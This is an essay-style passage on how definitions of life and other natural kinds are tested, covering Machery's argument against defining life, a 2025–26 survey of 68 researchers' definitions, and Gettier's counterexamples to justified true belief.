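# Defining life and other natural kinds: how definitions are tested and why they fail

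## Definitions, natural kinds and counterexamples

A definition of life is an attempt to state what all living things, and only living things, have in common. The best known one, which Gerald Joyce formulated in 1994 and NASA uses, is that life is "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". But Cleland and Chyba (2002) pointed out in *Defining 'Life'* that sterile animals are plainly alive and yet not capable of Darwinian evolution. The mule is one example.

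Such cases matter in practice because the designers of a probe that will look for life on Mars, or on Jupiter's moon Europa, must assume something about what life is before they can choose its instruments. But whether the mule refutes the definition depends on what sort of definition it is and what sort of category life is.

The microbiologist Radu Popa listed a large number of definitions of life, without trying to classify them, in *Chronology of Definitions and Interpretations of Life* (2004). He eventually lost count, after finding "at least three hundred, maybe four hundred", he told the science writer Carl Zimmer in an article quoted in the blog post *We don't know what life is ... (Zimmer)* (2007). Zimmer reports in *What Is Life?* (2021) that in 2011 the geneticist Edward Trifonov sorted the vocabulary of 123 definitions into groups and reduced them all to "self-reproduction with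 variations", a formula that a number of scientists disliked. In *What Lives?*, Bender, Kofman and colleagues (2025) asked researchers in several fields to define life in three sentences or fewer and analysed 68 answers; the full exchange appeared in July 2026 in a special issue, *What is Life?* (2026). None of these definitions is generally accepted, according to both Bender and colleagues and Persson, in *Life, Definition of* (2022). The counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because they include definitions that differ mainly in wording. Koh and Ling (2023), in *On the Liveliness of Artificial Life*, compared several recent definitions term by term and argued that most of them fit within a list of seven features that the biochemist Daniel Koshland drew up in 2002.

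### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Philosophers usually ask a definition for conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient. A necessary condition is one that everything of the kind must meet. A set of conditions is sufficient if anything that meets them all is thereby of the kind. Written out, a definition of a kind K by conditions C₁ to Cₙ is the claim that, for any x,

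x is a K if and only if x meets C₁ and C₂ and … and Cₙ.

The "only if" half is the claim that each condition is necessary, and a single K that lacks one of them makes it false. The mule is an apparent counterexample to this half of the Darwinian definition. The "if" half is the claim that the conditions are together sufficient, and it is false if something meets them all but is not a K.

The textbook example is "bachelor", which means an unmarried man. Neither being a man nor being unmarried is enough to make someone a bachelor, but the two together seem to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life* observes that male dogs, baby boys and widowers all fit the definition "unmarried male". Adding "human" excludes the dogs, and adding "adult" excludes the babies. (English speakers may well differ on whether widowers should be excluded.) Cleland and Chyba then ask how old a male has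 to be to count as an adult. There is no good answer, since ordinary usage has no exact birthday on which a boy becomes a possible bachelor. The definition now has a vague edge, which is a milder defect than a counterexample. There are males near the edge whom nobody can classify, but the definition covers every clear bachelor and no clear non-bachelor.

All of these repairs can be made without examining any bachelors. Zimmer, explaining Cleland's view, remarks that we could never discover that we were wrong about bachelors being unmarried men. It is much less clear whether a definition of life can be repaired this way.

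### What a counterexample can refute

A dictionary definition describes how people use a word, so a counterexample to it is a fact about usage. If people regularly apply "bachelor" to some group that the entry leaves out, the entry is inaccurate. A dictionary can still be useful with a fair number of these inaccuracies. Its purpose, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008), is to give readers enough information to understand the term, and two dictionaries can do so equally well with different information. Dictionaries are of little help with disputed scientific questions because they follow usage, which changes slowly.

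A stipulative definition assigns a meaning by decision. In Euclidean geometry, a triangle is a plane figure with three straight sides, and the slightly crooked sides of every drawn triangle are no objection to that definition. No counterexample can refute a stipulation, but stipulating doesn't help anyone who wants to learn about the world. If someone stipulates that swans are white birds with long necks, then storks count as swans and Australia's black swans do not, but ornithologists will go on classifying birds as they did before. Similarly, someone could stipulate that life is whatever reproduces and has carbon-based chemistry. That would exclude silicon-based life by definition, without telling us whether such life is possible.

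Some definitions are partly stipulative. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the name "explication" for a definition that keeps the central uses of a term and legislates about the rest. Set theory has a neat example in the ordered pair, the notion of two things taken in a particular order. What mathematicians need from it is one principle:

⟨x, y⟩ = ⟨u, v⟩ if and only if x = u and y = v.

Mathematicians define the ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. When x and y differ, x belongs to both of the inner sets and y to only one, so the order can be recovered, and two pairs are equal only if their first members are equal and their second members are equal. The definition also has the odd consequence that x is a member of a member of the pair, which nobody meant by "pair". Mathematicians accept this because a mismatch with the old meaning counts against an explication only if it stops the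 term from serving the purpose they wanted it for.

An operational definition defines a term by a procedure or measurement that someone can carry out. Suppose a clinic defines a fever as a thermometer reading of 38 °C or more. A patient who has just drunk hot tea may then have a fever by definition. If the clinic means only the reading by "fever", he is not a counterexample, and the definition is as safe as a stipulation. He becomes a counterexample once the doctors treat the reading as a sign of an illness, which he may or may not have. Most operational definitions in science are open to counterexamples in this way, because people choose the procedure for what it seems to indicate. The word "operational" is also used loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on life calls NASA's definition operational in the sense that it works well enough in practice to narrow down what researchers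 look at, but the definition does not specify any measurement. Cleland and Chyba ask how long a mission would have to wait for something on another planet to demonstrate that it can evolve.

A theoretical definition aims to state what a thing is by giving necessary and sufficient conditions, so one counterexample defeats it. The counterexample can be imaginary, because the definition must hold in all possible cases, not only actual ones. "George Washington is the first President of the United States" has no actual counterexample, but somebody else could have been first, so being the first President is not what it is to be George Washington. A definition of life that fits everything alive on Earth might likewise be correct only by accident. Astrobiologists want a definition that also covers undiscovered organisms, so they have reason to test it on hypothetical ones.

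The mule hardly matters if the Darwinian definition is a working rule for planning missions, because no one expects a mission to find a single sterile organism on its own. But it is a serious problem for a theoretical definition, and defenders would have to explain the mule or amend the definition. Authors often don't make clear which kind of definition they intend, and the Stanford entry on life suggests that doing so would resolve some of the disagreements.

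### Natural kinds

People seek a theoretical definition of life because they believe that life is a natural kind, a category whose members belong together because of how the world is and not because of human convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) contrasts zinc with an arbitrary grouping of Trajan's column, the number two and Julius Caesar. Between these lie categories such as "culinary vegetables" and "cars manufactured in Germany", which are not arbitrary, since they are useful to cooks and customs officers, but which reflect human interests. Bachelors and chairs also belong in this middle group. People single out unmarried men because marriage matters to them, and chairs because they want something to sit on. Cleland and Chyba hold that such categories exist only because of human concerns.

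What makes a kind natural is contested. One common requirement is that its members support inductive inference. Someone who measures the melting point of one pure sample of zinc learns something about all the others. White things do not form a natural kind by this standard, because the weight of one is no guide to the weight of the next. A stricter requirement is that there be no smooth transition from one kind to another. The chemical elements meet it, since a chlorine nucleus has seventeen protons, an argon nucleus has eighteen, and there is no atom in between. John Locke thought that genuine species would have gaps between them. He saw only gradations between the species we name, so he took those to be conventional. The same reasoning would count against life being a natural kind if the first cells arose from lifeless chemistry by small steps. Many philosophers reject the requirement,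 however. John Dupré, for instance, holds that there are many equally legitimate ways of dividing up the world, and that these divisions are real even though they cut across one another. On his view, gardeners who count calla lilies and canna lilies as lilies are not mistaken, and neither are botanists, who place neither plant in the genus *Lilium*.

Conventionalists deny that scientific classifications have any privilege over those of cooks. Weak conventionalists think science is unlikely to find nature's own divisions, while strong conventionalists think there are none to find. Ian Hacking replies to the strong view that people construct categories, but investigation can still show that some have real instances and others do not. For example, a British inquiry in the 1990s looked for cases of "satanic ritual abuse" and could substantiate none, while there was no such difficulty in finding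 cases of child abuse.

A list of the properties by which we recognise bachelors fully defines the category "bachelor", because there is nothing more to being a bachelor than having those properties. But something can have every property by which we normally recognise a natural kind and still not belong to it. In the seventeenth century people debated whether bats were birds, and given what anyone then knew about anatomy and physiology, a bat did seem more like a bird than like a rodent. Settling the question took a better understanding of mammals and birds, which people could not have gained by reflecting on the word "bird".

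According to the Stanford entry on life, most researchers take life to be a natural kind, and Persson says that definitions in the field most commonly aim to identify one. But Cleland and Chyba allow that life may not be a natural kind. In that case, how to define it will always be a matter of linguistic choice, and disputes about the mule would be about how to use the word "life".

### Properties, functions and inner structure

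Definitions also differ in whether they are based on observable properties, inner structure or function. A property-based definition lists observable features of the members, as when Locke described gold as a yellow body of a certain weight, malleable and fusible. A definition by inner structure describes what underlies those features. Locke called this the constitution of the "insensible parts" on which gold's visible qualities depend, though he could not say what it was. Chemists now define gold as the element whose atoms have 79 protons. A functional definition is based on what a thing does, whatever its material. A clock, for example, is a device that keeps time, whether it uses a pendulum, a quartz crystal or dripping water.

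All three approaches appear in the literature on life. The lists of characteristics in biology textbooks are mostly property-based. Definitions that require nucleic acids or proteins appeal to inner structure. The astronomer Carl Sagan worried that such definitions amount to "Earth chauvinism", because they treat the chemistry of the one biosphere we know as necessary for life. Trifonov's formula, "self-reproduction with variations", is functional and does not require cells, carbon or even chemistry. Joyce's formulation combines a function (evolving) with a restriction on the material (a chemical system) that excludes computer programs.

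### Errors in both directions

A definition can be wrong in two ways. A false inclusion meets the definition but does not belong to the kind. For example, if living things are whatever processes energy, then fire is alive. A false exclusion belongs to the kind but does not meet the definition, like a mule if life requires reproduction, or a parasite if life has to be self-sustaining. Koh and Ling call these false positives and false negatives, as in medical testing. Functional definitions are prone to false inclusions because unexpected things may perform the function, and structural definitions are prone to false exclusions because an organism might have a different structure.

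Correcting one kind of error tends to produce the other. Adding a condition with "and" can only shrink the class of things that meet the definition. If we require living things to contain DNA as well as process energy, we exclude fire, but we also exclude human red blood cells, which have a metabolism and no DNA. Adding an alternative with "or" can only enlarge the class. Koh and Ling's definition starts with a demanding list (a boundary, a program that can change, adaptation, regeneration, an energy system), then adds that an incomplete system also counts as alive if it contains a program and can reassemble into a living system for its own ends. This addition brings in biological viruses, which cannot reproduce without a host cell, but it also brings in computer viruses.

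Koh and Ling accept that result and conclude that computer viruses are alive. Zimmer quotes the biochemist Uwe Meierhenrich objecting to Trifonov's formula that a computer virus reproduces itself with variations and "is not alive". Meierhenrich thus regards the case as a false inclusion, while Koh and Ling think the definition has correctly revealed that computer viruses are alive. The definitions cannot settle this disagreement without an agreed verdict on the case.

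A case is borderline when competent judges disagree about it or have no settled verdict. Biological viruses are the standard example, and prions (misfolded proteins that force other proteins into their own shape) are almost as common an example. Koh and Ling cite an introductory microbiology course in which students debated whether viruses are alive, and 79% of them changed their opinion between the start and the end. The figure was 56% for a debate on genetic engineering and 25% for one on childhood immunisation. The students were beginners, so these figures do not measure what virologists think, but they suggest that people's initial verdicts on viruses are weak evidence. Someone's feeling that viruses are not alive does not refute a definition that includes them, whereas a mule is a clear counterexample to a definition that excludes it.

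## Deciding which concept to define, and for what purpose

The objection that a definition of life wrongly excludes mules has force only if the definition was meant to capture the same concept of life that the objector is using. Anyone defining life must therefore first choose which concept to define. One option is the everyday or "folk" concept, which guides ordinary people when they call an oak alive and a table not. Another is a concept suited to a single science, such as evolutionary biology. The most ambitious option is a scientific concept that would serve every discipline that deals with life, from molecular biology to environmental ethics.

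The philosopher Edouard Machery, in *Why I Stopped Worrying About the Definition of Life* (2012), turned this choice into an argument against defining life at all:

1. The concept of life is either the folk concept or a theoretical concept belonging to some science.
2. If it is the folk concept, nobody can define it.
3. If it is a theoretical concept, scientists may be able to define it, but they will end up with several different definitions and no way of choosing among them, which makes the project pointless.
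4. So defining life is either impossible or pointless.

Machery complains that people who define life rarely make the choice in premise 1. The philosopher Margaret Boden, for example, holds that a scientific definition can overrule some of our intuitions, but she also appeals to common sense about which things are alive. Machery thinks anyone who argues by counterexample will find it hard to avoid mixing the two. He reasons that two scientists who disagree about the right theoretical concept of life cannot use either of their own concepts to judge a disputed case without begging the question, so the concept they share must be the folk one. But this may not follow. Biologists who disagree about how to define life still share much technical knowledge about mules, including how their cells divide and what kills them, and their agreement that mules are alive may rest on that knowledge.

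### The everyday concept

Someone trying to define a folk concept such as life can start from one of two assumptions. The first is that people have a definition in their heads, perhaps without being able to state it, and that it produces their judgments about what is alive. The second is only that some definition fits those judgments, whatever produces them. In either case, the definer can set aside a few judgments as mistakes.

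Machery argues against the view that people have definitions in their heads. He first points out that philosophers have not agreed on a definition of justice or knowledge in two thousand years. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that ordinary concepts such as painting (the activity) have the same problem, since every proposed definition has a counterexample. A defender of the view can reply that people use everything they know when they classify things, so their classifications may not reveal the definition they hold.

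The experimental evidence is harder to explain away. If "murder" means "kill intentionally" plus some further conditions, then thinking about murder should take longer than thinking about killing, because it involves thinking about killing and something more. Fodor, Garrett, Walker and Parkes (1980) tested pairs like this in several experiments and found no difference in processing speed. A defender of definitions could reply that the mind stores a definition as a single unit and doesn't unpack it each time, but Machery considers this plainly ad hoc.

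He also cites Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis (1975) for the finding that people classify typical members of a category faster and more reliably than atypical ones. They are quicker to agree that a robin is a bird than that a penguin is. If people classified birds by applying a definition, we wouldn't expect this difference, because robins and penguins meet the definition equally well. But people could still have a definition, since someone who knows exactly what a prime number is will still recognise 7 as prime faster than 97. Some psychologists have therefore suggested that one mental process classifies things quickly and another consults the definition. Machery answers that they would then have to find some process that definitions help to explain, and most psychologists think there is none. He accepts that "prime number" and "bachelor" are exceptions, but people can state those definitions,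 and nobody would need to search for a definition of life if the folk concept were like that.

Machery infers that the concept of life resembles the concepts psychologists have studied, which is reasonable, though the evidence comes from other concepts. His case against the more modest project, finding a definition that merely fits people's judgments, is weaker. He surveys the main psychological theories of concepts. On one theory, people compare a thing with a prototype, a summary of the features most members have; on another, with remembered examples; and on a third, they ask which category would best explain its features. None of these theories implies that people treat any feature as necessary, so Machery concludes that no definition will fit their judgments.

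But a rule can lack any single necessary feature and still amount to a necessary and sufficient condition. Suppose people call something alive when it has at least two of the features F, G and H. Then, for any x,

x is judged alive if and only if x has (F and G) or (F and H) or (G and H).

The whole condition is necessary and sufficient, even though no single feature in it is necessary. Machery's argument does count against the usual kind of definition, a list of features that every living thing must have. Someone could save such a list by discarding the judgments that don't fit it, but Machery points out that they would have to discard many, and that different choices would yield different definitions. The resulting definition would tell us little about what people mean by "life".

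### The concepts of the sciences

Most people who define life say they want a scientific definition, and Machery defends them against two common complaints. The first is that scientists would be changing the subject, since their category would differ from the ordinary one. He replies that any serious scientific definition will count dogs and plants as alive and exclude rocks and cars, and that some disagreement with the ordinary category in other cases is acceptable. The second is that scientific definitions are mere stipulations. Machery answers that they describe classes that scientists take to be theoretically important, so they can be false.

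Machery's own objection is that too many sciences have a claim to the concept, and their researchers need it for different purposes. Researchers on the origin of life need a permissive definition that applies to systems simpler than any present-day cell. Researchers in artificial life, some of whom claim that computer programs can literally be alive, should prefer a demanding definition, because meeting a lax one would not be impressive. An evolutionary definition works well in a laboratory, where chemists can watch whether their molecules evolve, but poorly for a space probe. Machery expects progress to settle disagreements within a discipline, where researchers share tools and agree on what they are trying to explain, but he sees no reason to expect different disciplines to converge.

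Suppose, to adapt his illustration, that evolutionary biologists settle on properties A, B and C, astrobiologists on A, D and E, and artificial-life researchers on B, D and F. One could require all six properties, or accept anything that meets at least one of the three definitions. Either way, the result is a fourth definition, which needs its own defence. Choosing the definition closest to the folk concept doesn't help either. The three may differ only on cases that the folk concept leaves unclear, and it is odd to use a concept that scientists found inadequate to choose between its replacements.

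Even if life is a natural kind, Machery considers it far from certain that investigation will lead every discipline to the same definition, because nature often permits several useful classifications. The research is unfinished, so he could be wrong. There is also some evidence that he is too optimistic about agreement within single disciplines. *What is (synthetic) life?* reports interviews with synthetic biologists, who try to build or redesign living systems, and identifies four basic concepts of life among them. On one concept, life develops through stages marked by a list of properties. On another, it is a continuous process that nobody can define. Some interviewees expected there to be a general principle not yet discovered, and others treated life as an intuitive notion that depends on the observer. These concepts are looser than definitions, but a few more experiments seem unlikely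 to settle the disagreements between them.

Machery is sympathetic to the suggestion that each discipline should use its own definition of life for its own problems. He says only that accepting it means conceding his main point, which is that there is no way to decide between the different definitions. So his argument about scientific concepts, if it works, shows that no single definition can serve every discipline. It doesn't show that defining life for use in astrobiology is pointless. Many writers have since adopted this kind of pluralism. Parke (2020), in *Dimensions of life definitions*, describes it as popular but controversial, and adds that many so-called definitions are really working characterisations that a research group uses to guide its own work.

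### What researchers use definitions for

The published replies to Machery mostly concern purpose. In the fullest, *What are definitions of life good for?* (2017), Knuuttila and Loettgers object that Machery treats definitions as devices for sorting things into living and nonliving, as Cleland and Chyba do in their own case against defining life. They also describe an earlier reply, *Is defining life pointless?* (2017), in which Leonardo Bich and Sara Green treat definitions of life as operational, meaning that researchers can build, manipulate and test the proposed conditions in a laboratory. If a definition requires a self-maintaining boundary, for example, a chemist can try to make one and see what it does. A definition can be useful in this way even if it misclassifies some organisms, such as mules.

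This answers the charge that defining life is pointless, but only for experimental work. Knuuttila and Loettgers point out that life is often defined outside laboratories, and that Machery was mainly addressing other kinds of definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that operational definitions tend to be "philosophically shallow", which frustrates working scientists as well as philosophers. Such definitions can guide an experiment without explaining what life is.

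Knuuttila and Loettgers propose three other uses for definitions. A theoretical definition draws together ideas and experimental results, often from several fields, around a central concept. A transdisciplinary definition uses general terms that point towards several theories without favouring any of them, and it helps people from different disciplines talk to one another. The Darwinian definition fits this description fairly well, since "chemical system" is meaningful to chemists and "Darwinian evolution" to biologists. A diagnostic definition gives minimal instructions on which signs of life to look for on distant planets, where scientists can observe life only indirectly.

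Transdisciplinary definitions challenge Machery's premise 1, that a scientific concept of life must belong to the theoretical framework of a particular science. People can use a shared, somewhat vague formula to organise a conference or a research programme without expecting it to settle whether viruses are alive. Diagnostic definitions, however, do have to classify things. Parke points out that astrobiologists need some understanding of what counts as life both to plan a search and to agree on when it has succeeded. A diagnostic definition can omit much of what is true of life and still be useful, but it has to have a low rate of false positives.

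The chemist Steven Benner (2010), in *Q&A*, uses water to show how the choice of definition depends on its purpose. Chemists define water by its molecular composition, a definition that depends on atomic theory for its meaning. Someone who only wants to identify water in a flask may do better with its freezing point, boiling point and density.

According to Parke, the biologist Jack Szostak argued in 2012 that research on the origin of life can proceed perfectly well without worrying about how to define life. *Evolution, reproduction and definition of life* accepts that ordinary biology, including the study of viruses, is fruitful without a definition, but it treats newer fields such as origin-of-life research and astrobiology as different. *Origin of Evolution versus Origin of Life* goes further than Szostak and classes the line between living and nonliving systems as a matter of belief,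 not science.

Machery mentions a case that seems to count against Szostak's claim. In 1998, the chemist Günter von Kiedrowski and two colleagues relied explicitly on Joyce's definition in their work on self-copying molecules. They concluded that they should aim for exponential copying, because Darwinian selection appears to require it. The definition influenced what they tried to make, but they could have chosen the same target without it, since a chemist who wants to produce a system capable of Darwinian selection needs exponential copying whether or not anyone calls the result alive. Szostak's claim is therefore plausible where researchers can describe their target directly, but less convincing for a search on another planet, where nobody knows in advance what the target is made of.

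### What 68 researchers answered

If researchers in different fields shared a concept of life, their definitions might show it. A survey by Bender and colleagues, which appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in the journal *Biological Theory* in 2026, provides some evidence. According to the preprint, they emailed people whose published papers bore on the question of life. The 68 respondents worked in fourteen countries, 41 of them in the United States and nine in the United Kingdom. The team asked them to think as broadly as they wished, and not only about life on Earth, and allowed them to consult references and colleagues. Two of the four authors were among the respondents, and the team shortened a few of the answers.

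The respondents wrote their answers without seeing one another's, although they did discuss the subject in the published email exchange. By the time they checked their entries, they had read some of the others, so Bender and colleagues strongly discouraged changes at that stage.

The team first sorted the answers by hand into overlapping themes. The most common was dynamics, including self-organisation, at 29% according to the preprint's text (the accompanying list has 21 names, which would be 31%). Energy and thermodynamics appeared in 26% of answers, and information or pattern in 25%. Replication, evolution and heredity, which are central to the Darwinian definition, appeared in only 14 answers, or about a fifth. Seven people opposed any strong definition. The preprint reports that 57% of the answers defined life independently of any observer, while 43% defined it as partly relative to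 one, and that 54% treated life as continuous rather than all-or-nothing.

The team then used three language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, to compare the definitions in pairs. Each model rated how well two definitions agreed, from −1 for fundamentally opposed to 1 for fully aligned. It rated each pair three times in each order, so every final score r is the average of 18 ratings. The team converted the scores into distances by the formula

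d = √(2(1 − r)),

which makes the distance 0 for fully aligned definitions and 2 for fully opposed ones. A clustering program then repeatedly merged the two closest groups, and the team stopped it where further merging would have joined clearly different ideas. This left eight clusters, which Claude named.

| Cluster | Answers | An answer in the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Autonomy | 24 | Life is the same thing as cognition |
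| Dissipative Self-Organizing Systems | 21 | Life is a producer of statistical novelty |
| Self-Replicating Thermodynamic Systems | 8 | Life is living cells and everything they construct |
| Self-Sustaining Dynamic Patterns | 4 | Life is a pattern and process of love |
| Pragmatic Definitional Skepticism | 4 | Definitions are tools and not endpoints |
| Informational Self-Replication | 3 | Life is information that can replicate itself |
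| Perceptual Categorization | 2 | To be alive is to be considered alive by systems that consider themselves alive |
| Dynamic Relational Process | 2 | There is no life without proliferation and movement |

Bender and colleagues also clustered the answers separately with each model's scores. All three models treated 53.7% of the pairs in the same way, either always placing the two definitions together or always keeping them apart. The authors call this moderate stability, but it is less than it sounds, because any grouping with this many clusters keeps most pairs apart. In the groupings from Claude and Llama, roughly three quarters of all pairs are apart. If three unrelated groupings each separated three quarters of the pairs at random, they would all agree on

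(3/4)³ + (1/4)³ = 28/64 ≈ 44%

of them. If GPT-4o's grouping is similar in this respect, the observed figure is only about ten points better than chance.

The supplement to the published article shows how much the groupings differ. Llama groups the physicist Chris Adami, who defined life as self-replicating information, with two other people. GPT-4o groups him with eight people, but not with either of those two. The models also made mistakes in summarising the clusters. For example, Claude's largest cluster has 25 members, but its analysis reports each theme as a count out of 23.

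Bender and colleagues picked the respondents by hand and say that the group is not a representative sample. The survey therefore shows that informed people hold very different views, but not how common each view is among biologists. If three of the roughly 37 people who treated life as continuous had answered otherwise, the majority would have become an even split. The instruction to think beyond life on Earth may also have discouraged answers that mention particular materials.

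The similarity scores have a different weakness, because two definitions can be alike in wording and outlook but cover different cases. If we deleted the word "chemical" from the Darwinian definition, the new version would probably score as very similar to the old one, but it would no longer exclude computer programs. Asking researchers to classify the same cases, such as mules, viruses and flames, would be a better way to find out whether they share a concept.

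Bender and colleagues note that the two largest clusters overlap and hold 66% of the answers, which they take as a sign of emerging consensus. They also present life itself as a continuous landscape. But the scores only measure how similar sentences about life are to one another. Opinions about life could vary continuously even if the boundary between living and nonliving things were sharp.

### Individuals, processes and boundaries

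Even people who want to define the same concept for the same purpose can be defining different things. A definition of the form "for any x, x is alive if and only if…" is incomplete until it specifies what x can be. An individual organism metabolizes, whereas evolution happens to a population over generations. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* observes that many definitions list properties of both sorts. Parke sees nothing wrong with this in principle, but such a list can exclude everything if taken literally, since a single rabbit doesn't evolve and a population of rabbits has no skin. Anyone who proposes such a list has to explain how the two levels are connected, perhaps by counting an individual as alive if it belongs to an evolving population.

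The choice also affects a mission's instruments, Parke notes, since those that look for microbes do not look directly for evolution.

Whether "life" refers to a thing or a process also matters. The biochemist Jaime Gómez-Márquez (2021), in *What is life?*, defines life as a process that takes place in highly organised organic structures, and living beings as the systems in which it takes place. Douglas Brash, one of the 68 respondents, likewise said that it would be better to speak of "living" than of life. If life is a process, a dormant seed is a difficult case because almost nothing is happening in it. Someone who defines living things by their structure can say that the seed has the right structure, but then needs another way to distinguish it from a seed that has just died.

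Anyone defining life must also decide whether it has a boundary or comes in degrees. Parke remarks that a clean division would make it convenient to report a mission's results. But she thinks degrees make better sense of how life began, and would let a mission report something in between living and nonliving. A graded definition differs from one with a vague boundary. "Bachelor" has a vague boundary, but no clear bachelor is more of a bachelor than another. The biologist Daniel McShea, another of the respondents, thinks that life comes in degrees. He suggests that earthworms are probably very alive, viruses much less so, hurricanes only a little and rocks negligibly.

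McShea's view changes what counts as a counterexample. If a definition with a boundary counts hurricanes as alive, that is a false inclusion. A graded definition can give hurricanes a low score without error, so a critic would have to show that it ranks things wrongly, for instance by rating a hurricane as more alive than a mule.

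## Building a counterexample and judging whether it counts

Once someone has written a definition, the next step is to look for cases it gets wrong. Philosophers have had the most practice at this with definitions of knowledge. The standard definition was justified true belief until Edmund Gettier convinced most philosophers in a three-page paper that it was wrong. His cases are a good model because they are short and philosophers have since tried almost every possible way of answering them.

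### The test procedure

The first step is to state the conditions exactly. In Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, the definition is that a person S knows a proposition P if and only if

(i) P is true,
(ii) S believes P, and
(iii) S has a justification for believing P.

Defenders of a definition can stretch or shrink a vague condition to suit whatever case comes up. In the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, "justified" is the condition most obviously open to this, and Gettier states his assumptions about it at the start.

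The next step is to test whether each condition is necessary by removing it, keeping the others, and asking whether we still have a member of the kind. We remove only one condition at a time so that we can tell which one is responsible for the verdict. Suppose knowledge is defined as justified true belief, and we remove truth. An astronomer in the year 1000 may have had good reasons to believe that the sun goes round the Earth, but he didn't know it. If we remove justification instead, someone who correctly believes on a hunch that a coin will land heads doesn't know it either. Removing belief gives a less clear result. A nervous student who writes down the correct date in an exam, convinced that he is guessing, may well know the date.

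To find out whether the conditions are sufficient, we keep all of them and vary everything the definition doesn't mention, especially how the conditions came to be met. For example, the definition of knowledge requires a true belief and good reasons for it, but it doesn't require those reasons to be connected to what makes the belief true.

A critic needs to succeed in only one of these directions, as WritePhilosophy's student guide *Counterexamples* explains. The critic also has to check that the case meets (or fails) the conditions as stated, and then ask whether the verdict on it is more certain than the definition. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi argues that a counterexample never refutes a theory by itself, because an auxiliary assumption may be false instead. The crucial assumption, he argues, is that judging imaginary cases is a good way to learn about the subject.

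A verdict is firm if informed people agree on it for reasons that don't depend on which definition they prefer. The verdict that mules are alive is firm in this sense, but verdicts on whether viruses are alive are not.

### Smith, Jones and the ten coins

Gettier asks us to imagine that Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and ten minutes ago Smith counted the coins in Jones's pocket. So Smith has strong evidence for this proposition:

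(d) The man who will get the job is Jones, and Jones has ten coins in his pocket.

Smith sees that (d) entails another proposition, and he accepts it for that reason:

(e) The man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket.

But the president was wrong, and Smith himself will get the job. Smith also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. So (e) is true even though (d) is false. Smith believes (e) and is justified in believing it. But he doesn't know (e), since it is true because of the coins in his own pocket, which he has never counted.

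Whether Smith meets condition (iii) depends on two assumptions Gettier makes about justification. First, a person can be justified in believing something false, as Smith is with (d). Second, if someone is justified in believing a proposition and deduces another from it, he is justified in believing the other. Rejecting either assumption would remove the counterexample, but would have consequences that are hard to accept. If nobody could be justified in believing a falsehood, we would be justified only when our evidence guaranteed the truth, which it almost never does for things we learn from other people. If justification didn't carry over to what we deduce, correct reasoning from a well-supported claim could leave someone with an unjustified belief.

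One could also object that when Smith thinks about "the man who will get the job", he might just mean Jones, in which case his belief is false and there is no counterexample. Gettier's other case avoids this problem. Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, so he infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, a city he picked at random. Jones's car turns out to be rented, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

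Both cases follow a general recipe that the philosopher Linda Zagzebski described in 1994. The recipe starts with a justified belief that is false through bad luck, then adds good luck that makes it true after all. She argued that it works against any definition that allows someone's reasons to be good without guaranteeing the truth, whatever else the definition requires.

### Five possible replies

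A defender of a definition can respond to a counterexample in five ways:

1. Deny the verdict. The defender argues that the critic has misjudged the case, because Smith does know (e), or because he was never justified in believing it.
2. Exclude the case by decree. The defender announces that beliefs like Smith's are not "justified" in the intended sense, and gives no reason except that they cause trouble.
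3. Add a clause. The defender proposes a fourth condition that Smith doesn't meet.
4. Narrow the scope. The defender now claims only that the definition is correct for some cases, such as beliefs that people form without inferring them from anything.
5. Accept the odd result. The defender agrees that Smith seems not to know, but holds that he does know, because the definition is well enough supported to overrule appearances.

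Someone who denies the verdict and someone who accepts the odd result both say that Smith knows, but they need different arguments. The first has to point to something about Smith that the critic has overlooked, while the second has to show that the definition deserves more trust than our reaction to the case. Koh and Ling give the second kind of reply when they conclude that computer viruses are alive.

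Philosophers at first mostly tried to add a clause. According to *Gettier Across Cultures* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2015), they made dozens of proposals, none of which became widely accepted. A natural one is that S must not have inferred P from anything false. This deals with both of Gettier's cases, but not with one that Bertrand Russell had described earlier. Someone glances at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago and so forms a true belief about the time. She doesn't seem to know the time, but she hasn't inferred it from a false premise, since she gave no thought to whether the clock was working.

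The clause also wrongly excludes some cases of knowledge. In Ted Warfield's example, a speaker counts 53 people in the audience and infers that his 100 handouts will be enough. He has counted one person twice, so his premise is false, but surely he knows that he has enough handouts.

### The cost of adding conditions

Every added condition may exclude some genuine members of the kind, and small losses add up quickly. Suppose a definition of life lists seven conditions, as many as there are features in Koshland's list, and that each condition holds for 95% of living things. (The figure is invented, but a condition that held for 95% of organisms would look quite respectable.) If the conditions are independent of one another, the proportion of living things that meet all seven is

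0.95⁷ ≈ 0.698.

So the definition excludes about 30% of living things, even though each condition excludes only 5%.

The result depends heavily on whether living things fail the conditions independently. If the same 5% of living things fail every condition, requiring all seven excludes only that 5%. If nothing fails more than one condition, requiring all seven excludes 7 × 5% = 35%. The true figure must lie between 5% and 35%, whatever the correlations. Positive correlation, where things that fail one condition tend to fail others, lowers it.

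For example, suppose that 90% of living things meet every condition, and that each of the remaining 10% has an independent one-in-two chance of failing any given condition. Each condition still holds for 95% of living things overall. But the proportion that the whole list excludes is now

0.10 × (1 − 0.5⁷) ≈ 0.099,

or about 10%, a third of what it was under independence.

Real conditions for life are probably correlated in this way to some extent. A dormant spore doesn't grow, reproduce or respond much to its surroundings, so requiring all three excludes no more spores than requiring any one of them. The mule, by contrast, fails a reproduction requirement but meets nearly every other condition. Someone proposing a list therefore needs to know which organisms fail each condition, as well as how many. The percentages also depend on whether we count species or individual organisms, most of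 which are microbes.

Extra conditions do reduce false inclusions. A nonliving thing with an independent 50% chance of meeting each of the seven conditions would meet them all only 0.8% of the time. This reduction may justify excluding many genuine members in a diagnostic definition, but not in a theoretical one.

### Monster-barring

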